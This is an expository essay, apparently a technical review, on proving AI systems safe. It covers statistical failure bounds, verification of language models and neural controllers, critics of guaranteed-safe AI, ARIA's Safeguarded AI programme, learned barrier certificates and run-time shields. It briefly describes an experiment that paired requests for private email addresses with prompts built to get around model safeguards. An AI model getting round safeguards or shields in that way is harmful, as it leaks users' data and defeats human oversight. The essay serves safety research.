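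Testing can also give a quantitative bound, and it works on agents of any size. Suppose that an agent fails with probability $p$ on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident of a bound, one looks for the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

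A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of about 0.3%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million trials, and a single failure among them loosens it. (Nazeri and colleagues use a version with error allowed on both sides, which gives about $3.7/n$.)

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without intervention and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would complete the million miles without intervention 37% of the time, so the confidence in this conclusion is only 63%.

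A failure rate of one in a million actions may also be too high. An agent that takes a thousand actions a day takes 365,000 in a year. If each action fails with probability one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in the year is about 31%.

The bound also applies only to the distribution of situations that the trials came from, and small changes to that distribution can matter. In one experiment by Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful responses to a prompt at one sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, but gave four at a higher temperature. Attackers change much more than the temperature, since they choose the prompt.

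*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025) addresses this by specifying exactly which conversations a bound covers. Its method, C3LLM, links questions with similar meanings in a graph. A random walk on the graph produces a sequence of questions, and C3LLM computes a confidence interval for the probability that such a conversation leads to a catastrophic response. *Lumos* (2025) expresses a specification of this kind as a short program, which adds each question and reply to the prompt before sending the next question. A separate tool then classifies the replies as safe or unsafe. Even a valid bound doesn't account for an attacker whose questions aren't in the graph, or a harmful reply that the tool classifies as safe.

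Other statistical certificates for language models are still far from one in a million. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) sets a limit on the error rate and lets a model decline to answer when it is unsure. At strict limits, the best of three methods certified 80 of 716 combinations of model and task. Simple JSON output passed without the model ever declining, but open-ended factual questions failed even at a limit of 20%. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026), a system that passes school maths problems through several stages got a certificate only at limits of 30% or more. These experiments measure correctness rather than harm, and better models should do better. But no certificate can guarantee an error rate lower than the model's own unless the model is allowed to decline.

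### Inputs, surroundings and requirements

There are too many possible inputs for an exhaustive proof. With the same vocabulary as before, there are $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens, so splitting them into manageable pieces, as CROWN-Reach does with starting states, won't cover them. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore used a sample. They combined requests for private email addresses with instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards, and ran BEAVER on 300 of the resulting prompts. For each of the five models, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in this distribution would make the model leak an address more than 10% of the time.

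As with small controllers, proving a system unsafe was easier than proving it safe. On a test for toxic language, BEAVER proved the largest model risky on 279 of 300 prompts and safe on one, even though "safe" required only that at least 90% of responses be acceptable.

The requirement is also a stand-in for the property of interest. For toxicity, the oracle is another neural network that scores text, so the bound applies to that network's scores. For code, the oracle is a list of patterns. Wadhwa and colleagues note that no program can decide in general whether code is secure, so every evaluation has to use a substitute that a program can decide. The oracle is then part of the trusted base, and the guarantee depends on its being correct.

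None of these bounds includes a world model, so they, like open-loop proofs, don't cover what happens after someone reads the text or an agent acts on it. There is good evidence that network size matters less than the original argument assumes, but feedback over long periods, high-dimensional inputs and the lack of equations for an agent's surroundings all remain difficult.

### A guarantee can be about the output

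Dalrymple and colleagues write that the proof in the guaranteed-safe AI framework may be about "the AI system (or its output)". A guarantee therefore does not have to verify the policy, and the AI can remain uninterpretable.

This can make the problem much smaller. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a policy may be more complex than the world it acts in, as in chess, where the rules are simpler than a policy that plays well. By the same logic, a program can check whether a move is legal without understanding how the player chose it. A program could check an agent's payments in the same way. The check needs the amount, the recipient and the balance, and it is equally hard whether the agent has a thousand parameters or a trillion.

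The guarantee also doesn't have to be an absolute proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and the table shows what each level could mean for the pendulum.

| Level | Kind of verifier | Example for the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | An engineer finds the design convincing |
| 1–2 | Informal tests, then standardised ones | Simulations from chosen starting states |
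| 3 | Tests with randomised details | Simulations from random starting states |
| 4–5 | Automated search for failures, at level 5 using the system's internal states | A program that adjusts the starting state to make the rod fall |
| 6–7 | Search that would cover every case if it ran forever, at level 7 aimed at likely failures | Random sampling that eventually reaches every part of the starting range |
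| 8 | The same, with a known bound on what remains uncovered | A search that reports how much of the starting range is left |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero | CORA's proof |
| 10 | As level 9, with a proof that people can read | The same proof in a few pages |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. This is stricter than their definition, which also accepts an estimate that converges on the right value as computation increases. Such an estimate may still be useless after a day of computing. BEAVER's bounds have the form of level 9, but each covers only one prompt and one oracle. The statistical bounds are harder to assign to a level, because a 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong.

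So the argument from small controllers to large agents fails as a proof, although checking an email still requires a model of its reader.

### The critics' case

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the main problem is the physical world around the AI system. Proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and he argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no such rules. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used a verification tool to prove that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they didn't prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the total failure risk to programming, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

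Dickson also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesizer could know that a proof describes their actual machine, and that the machine has no hidden defect or back door. Users of an online chatbot have even less to inspect.

Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably compliant hardware with Tegmark, agrees with most of these specific points. In his reply to Dickson's post, he argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be provably safe. He also thinks the laws of physics needed for everyday engineering are already complete. He prioritizes infrastructure such as cryptography and hardware. He wants untrusted AI systems to supply designs or actions together with proofs that a trusted checker can easily verify.

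Another commenter on the same post accepts that software could carry a proof about its own behaviour, such as a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but asks how anyone would prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. That proof would need to describe every system the program might harm. This objection seems stronger to me than the one about physics, because it applies even where every component follows exact rules.

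Some of the disagreement is about how much the proponents promise. One reader of Dickson's post complains that he demands a simulation of the whole human body to prove DNA safe, when the proposal was only for synthesizers that provably can't make certain known pathogens. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues lists that narrow goal among the easy early targets, but it also describes an agent that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection is weak against a list of forbidden sequences but strong against the broader aim. He notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

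Dalrymple and colleagues summarise an answer by Sanjit Seshia and his co-authors to part of the specification problem. Engineers can require that the whole car avoid collisions, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian in every possible image. They can then split the proof into smaller obligations for the car's components. The verifier then has a usable requirement, but still needs a model of how pedestrians move.

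*Formal Verification is Overrated* raises the same concern about world models in general. The speaker argues that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather spend the effort analysing specific threats. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must operate in a world predictable enough to model. The second reply is less convincing, because an agent can cause harm that neither it nor anyone else predicted, and its own predictions may be encoded in weights that nobody can interpret.

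### Theorems about what no verifier can do

These are practical objections, and better tools or models could weaken them. Some critics make the stronger claim that mathematics rules out guarantees altogether.

The best-known theorem of this kind is Rice's, from 1953. It implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. For example, for any program Q, one can build an agent that runs Q to the end and then empties its owner's bank account. The agent is safe only if Q never ends. A verifier that worked for every agent could therefore determine whether any given program ends, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

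Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always answers and is always right, but it allows a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", as CORA does. It also allows complete proofs about programs that engineers have designed to be proved correct, as Omohundro points out. The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed network that reads a limited amount of text and takes a limited number of steps, because a program could in principle check every case, though this would take far too long to be practical. An agent that can write and run programs of any length is closer to the situation the theorem describes.

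Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* also describes the limits as fundamental. It reports that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI verifying the meaning of its own output are NP-complete. Like the result for ReLU networks, this is a result about the worst case.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million random digits have high complexity, because there is usually no shorter way to produce them than to list them. Hasan encodes an input, the AI's output and the policy it must follow as a single string $x$. He writes $P(x)$ for the statement that the output complies, and $K(x)$ for the complexity of the string. He proves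 that for any fixed, sound system of proof, once $n$ is large enough, no statement of the form

$$P(x)\ \text{and}\ K(x)>n$$

has a proof.

Suppose, for contradiction, that such proofs existed for arbitrarily large $n$. A short program could search through all proofs until it found one for a given $n$, and then output the string $x$ in that proof. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus the digits of $n$. If the fixed part takes 100,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the whole program takes only slightly more than 100,000 bits. But it outputs a string that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits.

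Hasan's theorem is about proving compliance and high complexity together, so it doesn't support his conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. Suppose the policy forbids payments above 200 pounds, and an agent proposes to pay 50 pounds with a million random digits as the payment reference. The proposal is highly complex, but a checker can confirm that it complies by reading the amount. The checker can't prove that the digits have no short description, but safety doesn't require that proof. Hasan himself recommends attaching a proof to each output, which is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

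### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest change of direction in this field might look like evidence for the critics. It happened in Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024, originally under Dalrymple. Under its first thesis, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs first.

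In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning track, which was meant to develop specialised AI for this workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the track was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. He also said that the selection would more likely than not have ended with no successful team.

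A new thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, confirms that £18 million intended for fine-tuning AI models went instead to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann gives the speed of AI progress as one reason for the changes. The other is that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

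Neither reason is an admission that verification is too hard. The programme put more money into verification, and it expects AI to make proofs cheaper. Dalrymple attributes the new focus on software to the need for results sooner, although it also favours targets that follow exact rules. Ammann does acknowledge the difficulty with neural controllers, writing that a closed-form proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. The programme is betting on learned certificates for such cases.

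## Proving a policy safe with a learned certificate

A certificate is a function of the system's state that lets a verifier prove a policy safe for all time without computing a chain of reachable sets. The verifier has to show that the function's value changes in a particular way over one step under the policy, from every state in a region.

The controller $u=-0.5x$ from earlier, which halves $x$ at every step, makes a good first example. Suppose $x$ starts between −1 and 1, and every state beyond 2 in either direction is unsafe. Take the function $B(x)=x^2-1$. It is at most 0 on all the starting states and greater than 3 on all the unsafe ones. If $B(x)\le 0$, then $x^2\le 1$, and so the next state, $0.5x$, satisfies

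$$B(0.5x)=0.25x^2-1\le -0.75.$$

From any state where $B$ is at most 0, the system therefore moves to another state where $B$ is at most 0. The same argument applies to each later state, so $x$ never exceeds 1, let alone 2.

Even very crude arithmetic can carry out this check. Tracking the ranges of $x$ and $u$ separately, which failed in reachability analysis, puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5, which is too wide here too. The method works if the verifier splits the range of $x$ at zero. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0, so the next state lies between −0.5 and 1, where $B$ is at most 0. The other half works the same way, so two small calculations prove the policy safe at every future step.

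### Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and supermartingales

The function $B$ is a barrier function. For a plant $f$ and a policy $\pi$, its conditions are

$$\begin{aligned}&B(x)\le 0 &&\text{for every starting state},\\ &B(x)>0 &&\text{for every unsafe state},\\ &B(f(x,\pi(x)))\le 0 &&\text{whenever } B(x)\le 0.\end{aligned}$$

Together these conditions guarantee that the system never becomes unsafe. The states where $B$ is at most 0 form an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside. Many papers reverse the signs. In continuous time there is no next state, so the last condition instead requires $B$ to be decreasing wherever it equals 0. A barrier function doesn't prove that the controller achieves its goal. For example, a plant that never moves, with $x'=x$, passes the check above with the same $B$.

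A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles down. It behaves like energy in a machine with friction, and its conditions, for a target state at 0, are

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ for } x\ne 0,\qquad V(f(x,\pi(x)))\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In the example, $V(x)=x^2$ works with $\kappa=0.75$. For harder plants the last condition usually holds only near the target. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore check it inside a chosen box, for the states where $V$ is below some threshold. They also check that the next state is still in the box, since the proof covers nothing outside it. Every run from this set, the region of attraction, converges to the target.

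If the plant is random, no function may satisfy such conditions with certainty. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale for this case. It is a function $V\ge 0$ with

$$\begin{aligned}&V(x)\le 1 &&\text{for every starting state},\\ &V(x)\ge \tfrac{1}{1-p} &&\text{for every unsafe state},\\ &\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\le V(x)-\varepsilon &&\text{outside the target, while } V(x)\le\tfrac{1}{1-p}.\end{aligned}$$

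Here $x'$ is the random next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the randomness, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed positive number. The certificate guarantees that, with probability at least $p$, the system reaches the target without first becoming unsafe. This is because a quantity that starts at 1, never goes below 0 and falls on average has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100. If the chance were higher, the quantity's average would have to rise.

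Suppose each step halves $x$ and then adds a random push with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. With $V(x)=x^2$, the expected next value is $0.25x^2+0.09$, which is lower than $x^2$ by at least 0.03 whenever $x$ is more than 0.4 from zero. The unsafe states have $V\ge 4$, so $p$ is 75%. If the pushes follow a normal distribution and the target widens to within 0.6 of zero, $V(x)=x^4$ also works and gives about 94%. The actual chance of reaching an unsafe state before this wider target is less than one in a million. Both bounds are sound, but their strength depends on which function is found.

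This is the kind of quantitative assurance that Dalrymple and colleagues want from a verifier. High values of $p$ are hard to prove because they require a steep function, which can change a lot between neighbouring states. To prove a probability of 99.9999%, the function must rise from at most 1 on the starting states to a million on the unsafe ones. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, have the network represent the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. With this change and tighter bounds on steepness, they verified probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

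### Training a certificate

The function $x^2-1$ was easy to find, but for most plants nobody can guess a suitable function, so researchers train a neural network to be one. The usual method, counterexample-guided synthesis, starts with a sample of states and adjusts the certificate, and often the controller too, until the conditions hold on the sample. It then searches for states that violate the conditions, adds them to the sample, and trains again. When the search stops finding violations, a sound verifier tries to prove that the conditions hold for every state in the region. If the proof fails, training resumes.

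Shi and colleagues point out a weakness in this loop. It removes individual bad states, but the final verifier works with bounds over whole sets of states, and those bounds can be loose even when the network satisfies the conditions everywhere. For a planar quadrotor that estimates its position from lidar readings, an earlier counterexample-guided method trained its networks in 7.5 minutes, but the proof then took 8.9 hours.

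The paper's own method, CT-BaB, divides the box of states into pieces, computes a bound on the worst violation in each piece, and trains the networks to lower that bound. After each pass through the data, it splits each failing piece in two. For the lidar quadrotor, the number of pieces grew from 44,032 to 20 million, and 94% of them passed by the end of training. The verifier started from these pieces and finished the proof in 0.8 hours. Training took 2 hours, so the total time fell from 9 hours to 2.8, and the certified region was 164 times larger.

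Some conditions need no checking, because the network's design guarantees them. For instance, Shi and colleagues build $V$ from terms that are zero at the target and positive everywhere else. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses special network architectures for the same purpose. The condition about the next state always has to be checked.

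### What the verifier still has to prove

That condition involves $V(f(x,\pi(x)))$, which passes the state through the controller, then the plant's equations, then the certificate. The verifier has to compare the result with $V(x)$ for every state in the region. This chain is much shorter than fifty copies of the controller in a row, but the certificate adds another network, and the region is usually far larger than the set of starting states in a reachability problem.

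The simplest way to cover a region is to divide it into cells and bound the condition on each one. With cells of side 0.01, a region that runs from −1 to 1 in each of $d$ variables has $200^d$ cells, which is 1.6 billion for $d=4$ and about $4\times10^{27}$ for $d=12$. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would take under two seconds for $d=4$ and about 130 billion years for $d=12$.

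Adaptive splitting avoids most of these cells. It starts with a few large ones and splits a cell only if its bound is inconclusive. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) found that small cells cluster where the barrier function or its condition is close to zero, and large cells suffice elsewhere. They verified one barrier network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons in 1.66 seconds, using 1,432 cells. dReal, a solver that works with the exact formulas, took 635 seconds for the same network.

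Another network of the same size took 36 minutes and 3 million regions. The plant was apparently a cart-pole with four state variables, while most of the other plants have two. Three million regions is far fewer than 1.6 billion, but about two thousand times as many as in the easiest case. Vertovec and colleagues prove only that some safe command exists at every state, so a neural policy could still choose an unsafe one.

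### What researchers have certified so far

A different kind of certificate, the contraction metric, has been used with the most state variables. It is a way of measuring distance under which any two runs of the system get closer together. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and a contraction metric together for a quadrotor with ten state variables in under ten minutes.

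The method bounds a matrix over the whole region at once and then checks its extreme cases. A direct approach would check $2^{100}$ cases, but a theorem from earlier work reduces the number to $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The method also rearranges the formula before bounding it. The proof requires a value that is never positive. In a small example, the original arrangement gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5 and an equivalent one gives −5 to 0, so only the second succeeds.

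The table compares these results. For Shi and colleagues, the last column gives the certified region as a share of the box they examined, calculated from their reported volumes.

| Source and plant | State variables | Certificate | Time to check | Certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, pendulum | 2 | network, 40 hidden neurons | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Shi and colleagues, cart-pole | 4 | quadratic formula | 2.7 s | 8% |
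| Shi and colleagues, planar quadrotor | 6 | quadratic formula | 49 s | 1% |
| Shi and colleagues, planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | quadratic formula | 0.8 h | 0.1% |
| Vertovec and colleagues, probably cart-pole | 4 | network, 128 hidden neurons | 36 min | safe command exists, no policy verified |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues, quadrotor | 10 | network | under 10 min with training | runs converge while inside the region |

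The percentages fall partly because of geometry. A quadratic formula certifies an ellipsoid, and an ellipsoid inside a box can fill at most 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight. Estimating the state also adds dimensions. The lidar quadrotor has only four physical state variables, but its controller receives estimates of them, so the four estimation errors count as state variables too.

The controllers are also tiny. Those of Shi and colleagues have eight neurons per hidden layer, fewer than most networks in ARCH-COMP. The cart-pole result is hard to compare with CORA's apparently weaker one, which covered ten seconds from a small part of the starting range. The tasks differ, and Shi and colleagues could train their controller to suit the proof, while CORA had to verify the controller it was given. Žikelić and colleagues' method can in principle certify a fixed policy too, but fixing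 the policy gives up much of the freedom that makes training for verification work.

Harapanahalli and colleagues' result is good evidence that ten state variables aren't a barrier in themselves. But their region doesn't have to be invariant. Two runs approach each other only while they stay in it, so a full safety proof would still have to show that they stay there. Each extra variable doubles the number of extreme cases, which passes a million at twenty variables.

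### ARIA's bet on neural certificates

Ammann argues for pursuing neural certificates in cases like the power grid because a certificate is much easier to check than to find, and because the "checker stays small and trusted" while AI does the searching.

Both hold well for certificates that are ordinary formulas. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose certificates, and where necessary control policies, for 105 problems. For each proposal, the system lists the conditions that need proof. Solvers attempt most of them first, and any still unproved go to an AI agent that writes proofs in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The agent can't alter the statement it has to prove. The system verified 81 of the 105 problems, including 22 whose certificates the solvers alone couldn't verify.

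In one problem, the model proposed a policy for a plant with two state variables, with the unit disc as the invariant set. The solvers quickly proved three of the four conditions. The fourth, that the plant always moves inward at the edge of the disc, contained a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time. The agent proved this condition in Lean on its third attempt, by showing that $1-x_1^2-x_2^2$, which is zero on the edge and positive inside, increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the edge.

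These certificates and policies contain no neural networks. For networks, most of the evidence suggests that checking takes longer than training. In *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), a typical round of retraining took 1.41 seconds for the learner and 11.3 seconds for the checker, which evaluated the certificate's conditions 64 million times. The earlier method for the lidar quadrotor spent about 70 times as long on the proof as on training. With CT-BaB, training took longer than the proof, so checking can be the faster part, but only when much of the verification work is done during training.

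The checker isn't small either. Shi and colleagues rely on alpha-beta-CROWN, which examined 2.7 billion pieces for the lidar quadrotor. A proof that listed them for a kernel like Lean's to check would have over a billion entries. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on a neural network that doses an antibiotic, notes a similar weakness in solvers, where a bug could invalidate its proof.

A power grid has far more variables than any of these plants. In the simplest standard model, each generator adds two variables, the angle and speed of its rotor, so a grid with 50 generators has 100. Harapanahalli and colleagues' method would have to check about $10^{30}$ extreme cases for a grid that size. *SCORE* (2026) compares several methods, under a ten-minute time limit, on a linear plant of adjustable size. Neural certificates with an exact solver handled at most two variables. A statistical method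 handled 500, but it doesn't give a proof.

The most promising answer is to certify the parts of a grid separately, and Ammann's programme is funding theory on how to combine such results. Take two plants that affect each other slightly:

$$x'=0.5x+0.1y,\qquad y'=0.5y+0.1x.$$

If both values start between −1 and 1, each next value is at most 0.6 in absolute value, so both stay in range. Each plant can be checked separately, assuming only a range for its neighbour's value. A thousand plants connected this way would need a thousand small checks, whereas the number of cells in a joint grid would grow exponentially with the number of plants.

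Separate checks stop working when the parts affect each other strongly. With $x'=0.5x+0.6y$ and $y'=0.5y-0.6x$, they allow values up to 1.1, so they fail. The pair is still stable, because $x^2+y^2$ shrinks by 39% at every step, but only a certificate that covers both plants can show this. A disturbance in one part of a power grid can spread quickly to others, so separate checks may often fail there. ARIA's bet seems reasonable for a local controller with a few state variables, but the published experiments cover much smaller systems than a whole grid, and Ammann reports no result for a whole grid.

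A certificate also depends on the plant model. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition problem in which a small neural network replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor, so that verifiers don't have to handle trigonometric functions. A certificate for this problem covers the replacement network, and it applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

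### What a certificate for a software agent would need

The method can also apply to software. Programmers have long proved loops correct by finding a property that holds at the start and that each pass preserves, which is the same argument as for a barrier function. So one could try the method on the agent that makes payments from a bank account.

Let $s$ be the amount in pounds that the agent has paid out today, and call a state unsafe if $s>200$. The obvious barrier function is $B(s)=s-200$. To verify it, we must show that from any state with $s\le 200$, the next payment $a$ satisfies $s+a\le 200$. This is hard because the language model chooses $a$ based on all the text it has received. The state must therefore include that text, and there are far too many possible texts to check one by one.

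Adaptive splitting doesn't help much with text. It works for a pendulum because nearby states have similar successors, so one bound covers a whole cell. But similar strings of text can mean very different things. Adding a zero turns a request for 20 pounds into one for 200, and inserting "not" can reverse an instruction.

The dynamics are a further problem once the agent sends email, because they then include how people respond. A supermartingale can allow for unpredictable responses, but its condition is about an average, and computing that average requires probabilities for the responses. The unsafe set is easy to write down for a daily limit, but not for harm to the owner.

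A small program can enforce the payment limit by keeping the running total and refusing any payment that would take it past 200 pounds. The check on $B$ then succeeds whatever the language model proposes, but the proof is now about the small program rather than the policy.

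## Shields that check each action at run time

A shield is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces any it cannot show to be safe. One example is a program that refuses any payment over the daily limit. Aircraft already carry shields. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An on-board system called Auto GCAS then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, the usual engineering name for shielding.

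Auto GCAS doesn't need a model of the pilot, so it would act the same way for an expert, an unconscious student or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes.

### One pass through the loop

At each control step, the shield observes the current state $x$, and the policy proposes an action $u$. The shield uses the plant model $f$ to predict the next state, $f(x,u)$, and checks whether it lies in a safe set $S$. If it does, the proposal passes. If it doesn't, the shield substitutes a backup action $b(x)$. The action that reaches the plant is therefore

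$$a=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } f(x,u)\in S,\\ b(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Before the system runs, someone has to prove that $S$ contains no unsafe states and that the backup action never leaves it:

$$f(x,b(x))\in S\quad\text{for every } x\in S.$$

A system that starts in $S$ then stays there, whichever branch the shield takes. $S$ is therefore an invariant set, as with a barrier function, but the condition no longer includes the policy $\pi$. The shield checks only the action it has just received, so it doesn't need to compute what the policy would do in other states.

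The set $S$ is usually smaller than the set of permitted states. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car driving toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

For example, a car might be 50 m from a wall, travelling at 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it at 5 m/s². It needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from speed $v$, so $S$ contains the states where the distance $d$ to the wall is at least $v^2/10$. The car needs 40 m and has 50 m, so it starts in $S$. The shield checks a new proposal every half second.

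Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Half a second later the car would be 39.75 m from the wall at 21 m/s and would need 44.1 m to stop, so the shield blocks the action and brakes instead. If the policy proposes to coast, the car would have 40 m left and need 40 m to stop, so the shield allows it. From then on the shield blocks everything except full braking, and the car stops four seconds later, just touching the wall.

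The proof for the backup action is short. Braking for $t$ seconds reduces the distance to the wall by $vt-2.5t^2$. It reduces the stopping distance by the same amount, from $v^2/10$ to $(v-5t)^2/10$. The difference between the two distances doesn't change, so if the car could stop before the wall when it began braking, it still can.

### When the real brakes are weaker than the model

Now suppose the real car brakes at only 4 m/s². The shield still permits the coast, after which the car needs 50 m to stop but has only 40 m. It hits the wall at $\sqrt{400-2\cdot4\cdot40}$, or about 9 m/s. The proof was correct for the model, but the model assumed stronger brakes than the car has. If the shield had braked immediately, even the weaker brakes would have stopped the car in exactly 50 m, so the permitted coast caused the crash.

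One remedy is to give the shield a range of braking strengths, say 4 to 5 m/s², and make it check each action against the weakest. It then blocks the coasting action, but a car with good brakes has to keep 10 m more clear road at this speed than it needs.

A shield can also make model errors more dangerous. A policy trained to arrive quickly can do so sooner by using all the room the shield allows, so it may spend more time at the edge of $S$ than a cautious driver would. At the edge, even a small model error can cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should increase confidence in safety, not replace all confidence in the main controller.

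### Where the safe set comes from

The Simplex architecture is an early and simple form of shield. In Crenshaw's (2008) account of Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a high-performance controller runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler, trusted controller when the first one's actions may be unsafe. The same method works in ordinary software. A programmer can run a fast, untested sorting program, check that its output is in order and contains the right items, and use a slow, proven program if the check fails.

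In Simplex, the safe set $S$ contains the states from which the trusted controller provably keeps the system safe. Finding those states still means verifying a small controller, but engineers can choose one that is easy to verify, such as a linear formula. The spacecraft that CORA couldn't verify could in principle have a shield of this kind, which wouldn't require a proof about its 512-neuron network.

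In the traditional design, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) later return control to the neural controller and retrain it to propose fewer unsafe actions. They tried this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

A trusted controller may be more cautious than necessary, so its safe set can be too small. Hamilton-Jacobi methods are used to find the largest safe set. For each state, they compute how close the system will come to breaking its limits if it takes the best available actions from then on. For the car, this value is $d-v^2/10$, the distance left when it stops, and the safe set contains every state where the value is at least zero.

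Most plants have no such formula, so the standard method stores the value at every point of a grid. With 100 grid points per variable and four bytes per number, a plant with four state variables takes 400 megabytes, and one with six takes 4 terabytes. A plain grid therefore becomes impractical at about five or six variables, far fewer than the twelve of a quadrotor.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid the grid with a backup manoeuvre. They start from a small set of states already known to be safe, such as steady level flight, and a manoeuvre that brings the aircraft back there. During the flight, a computer simulates this manoeuvre from the current state $x$ for $T$ seconds and computes

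$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{h_b(\varphi_b(T,x)),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T}h(\varphi_b(\theta,x))\Big\}.$$

Here $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the simulated state after $\theta$ seconds, $h$ is the margin to the nearest limit, and $h_b$ is the margin by which a state lies inside the small safe set. If $h_I(x)\ge 0$, the aircraft can return to level flight without breaking a limit. With twelve state variables, the simulation tracks twelve numbers, whereas the grid would need $10^{24}$. However, $S$ leaves out every state that only some other manoeuvre could rescue.

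The method of Singletary and colleagues is also a barrier-function filter, which changes the proposed command as little as safety allows. When the policy in the car example outputs 2 m/s², Simplex brakes at 5 m/s². A filter would instead apply the nearest acceleration that keeps the car in $S$, which is 0. Most filters find this command by solving a small optimization problem at every step. The proof only has to show that some safe command always exists, and Vertovec and colleagues proved this for their barrier networks.

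For aircraft, the usual filter needs derivatives that take a lot of computation, so Singletary and colleagues blend the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, using more of the backup as the aircraft approaches a limit. They tested this on a modified F-16 in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits on acceleration, altitude and area every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Fourteen successes are weak statistical evidence, because even if they had been independent random trials, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%. The case for this shield therefore rests mainly on the proof and on the aircraft model.

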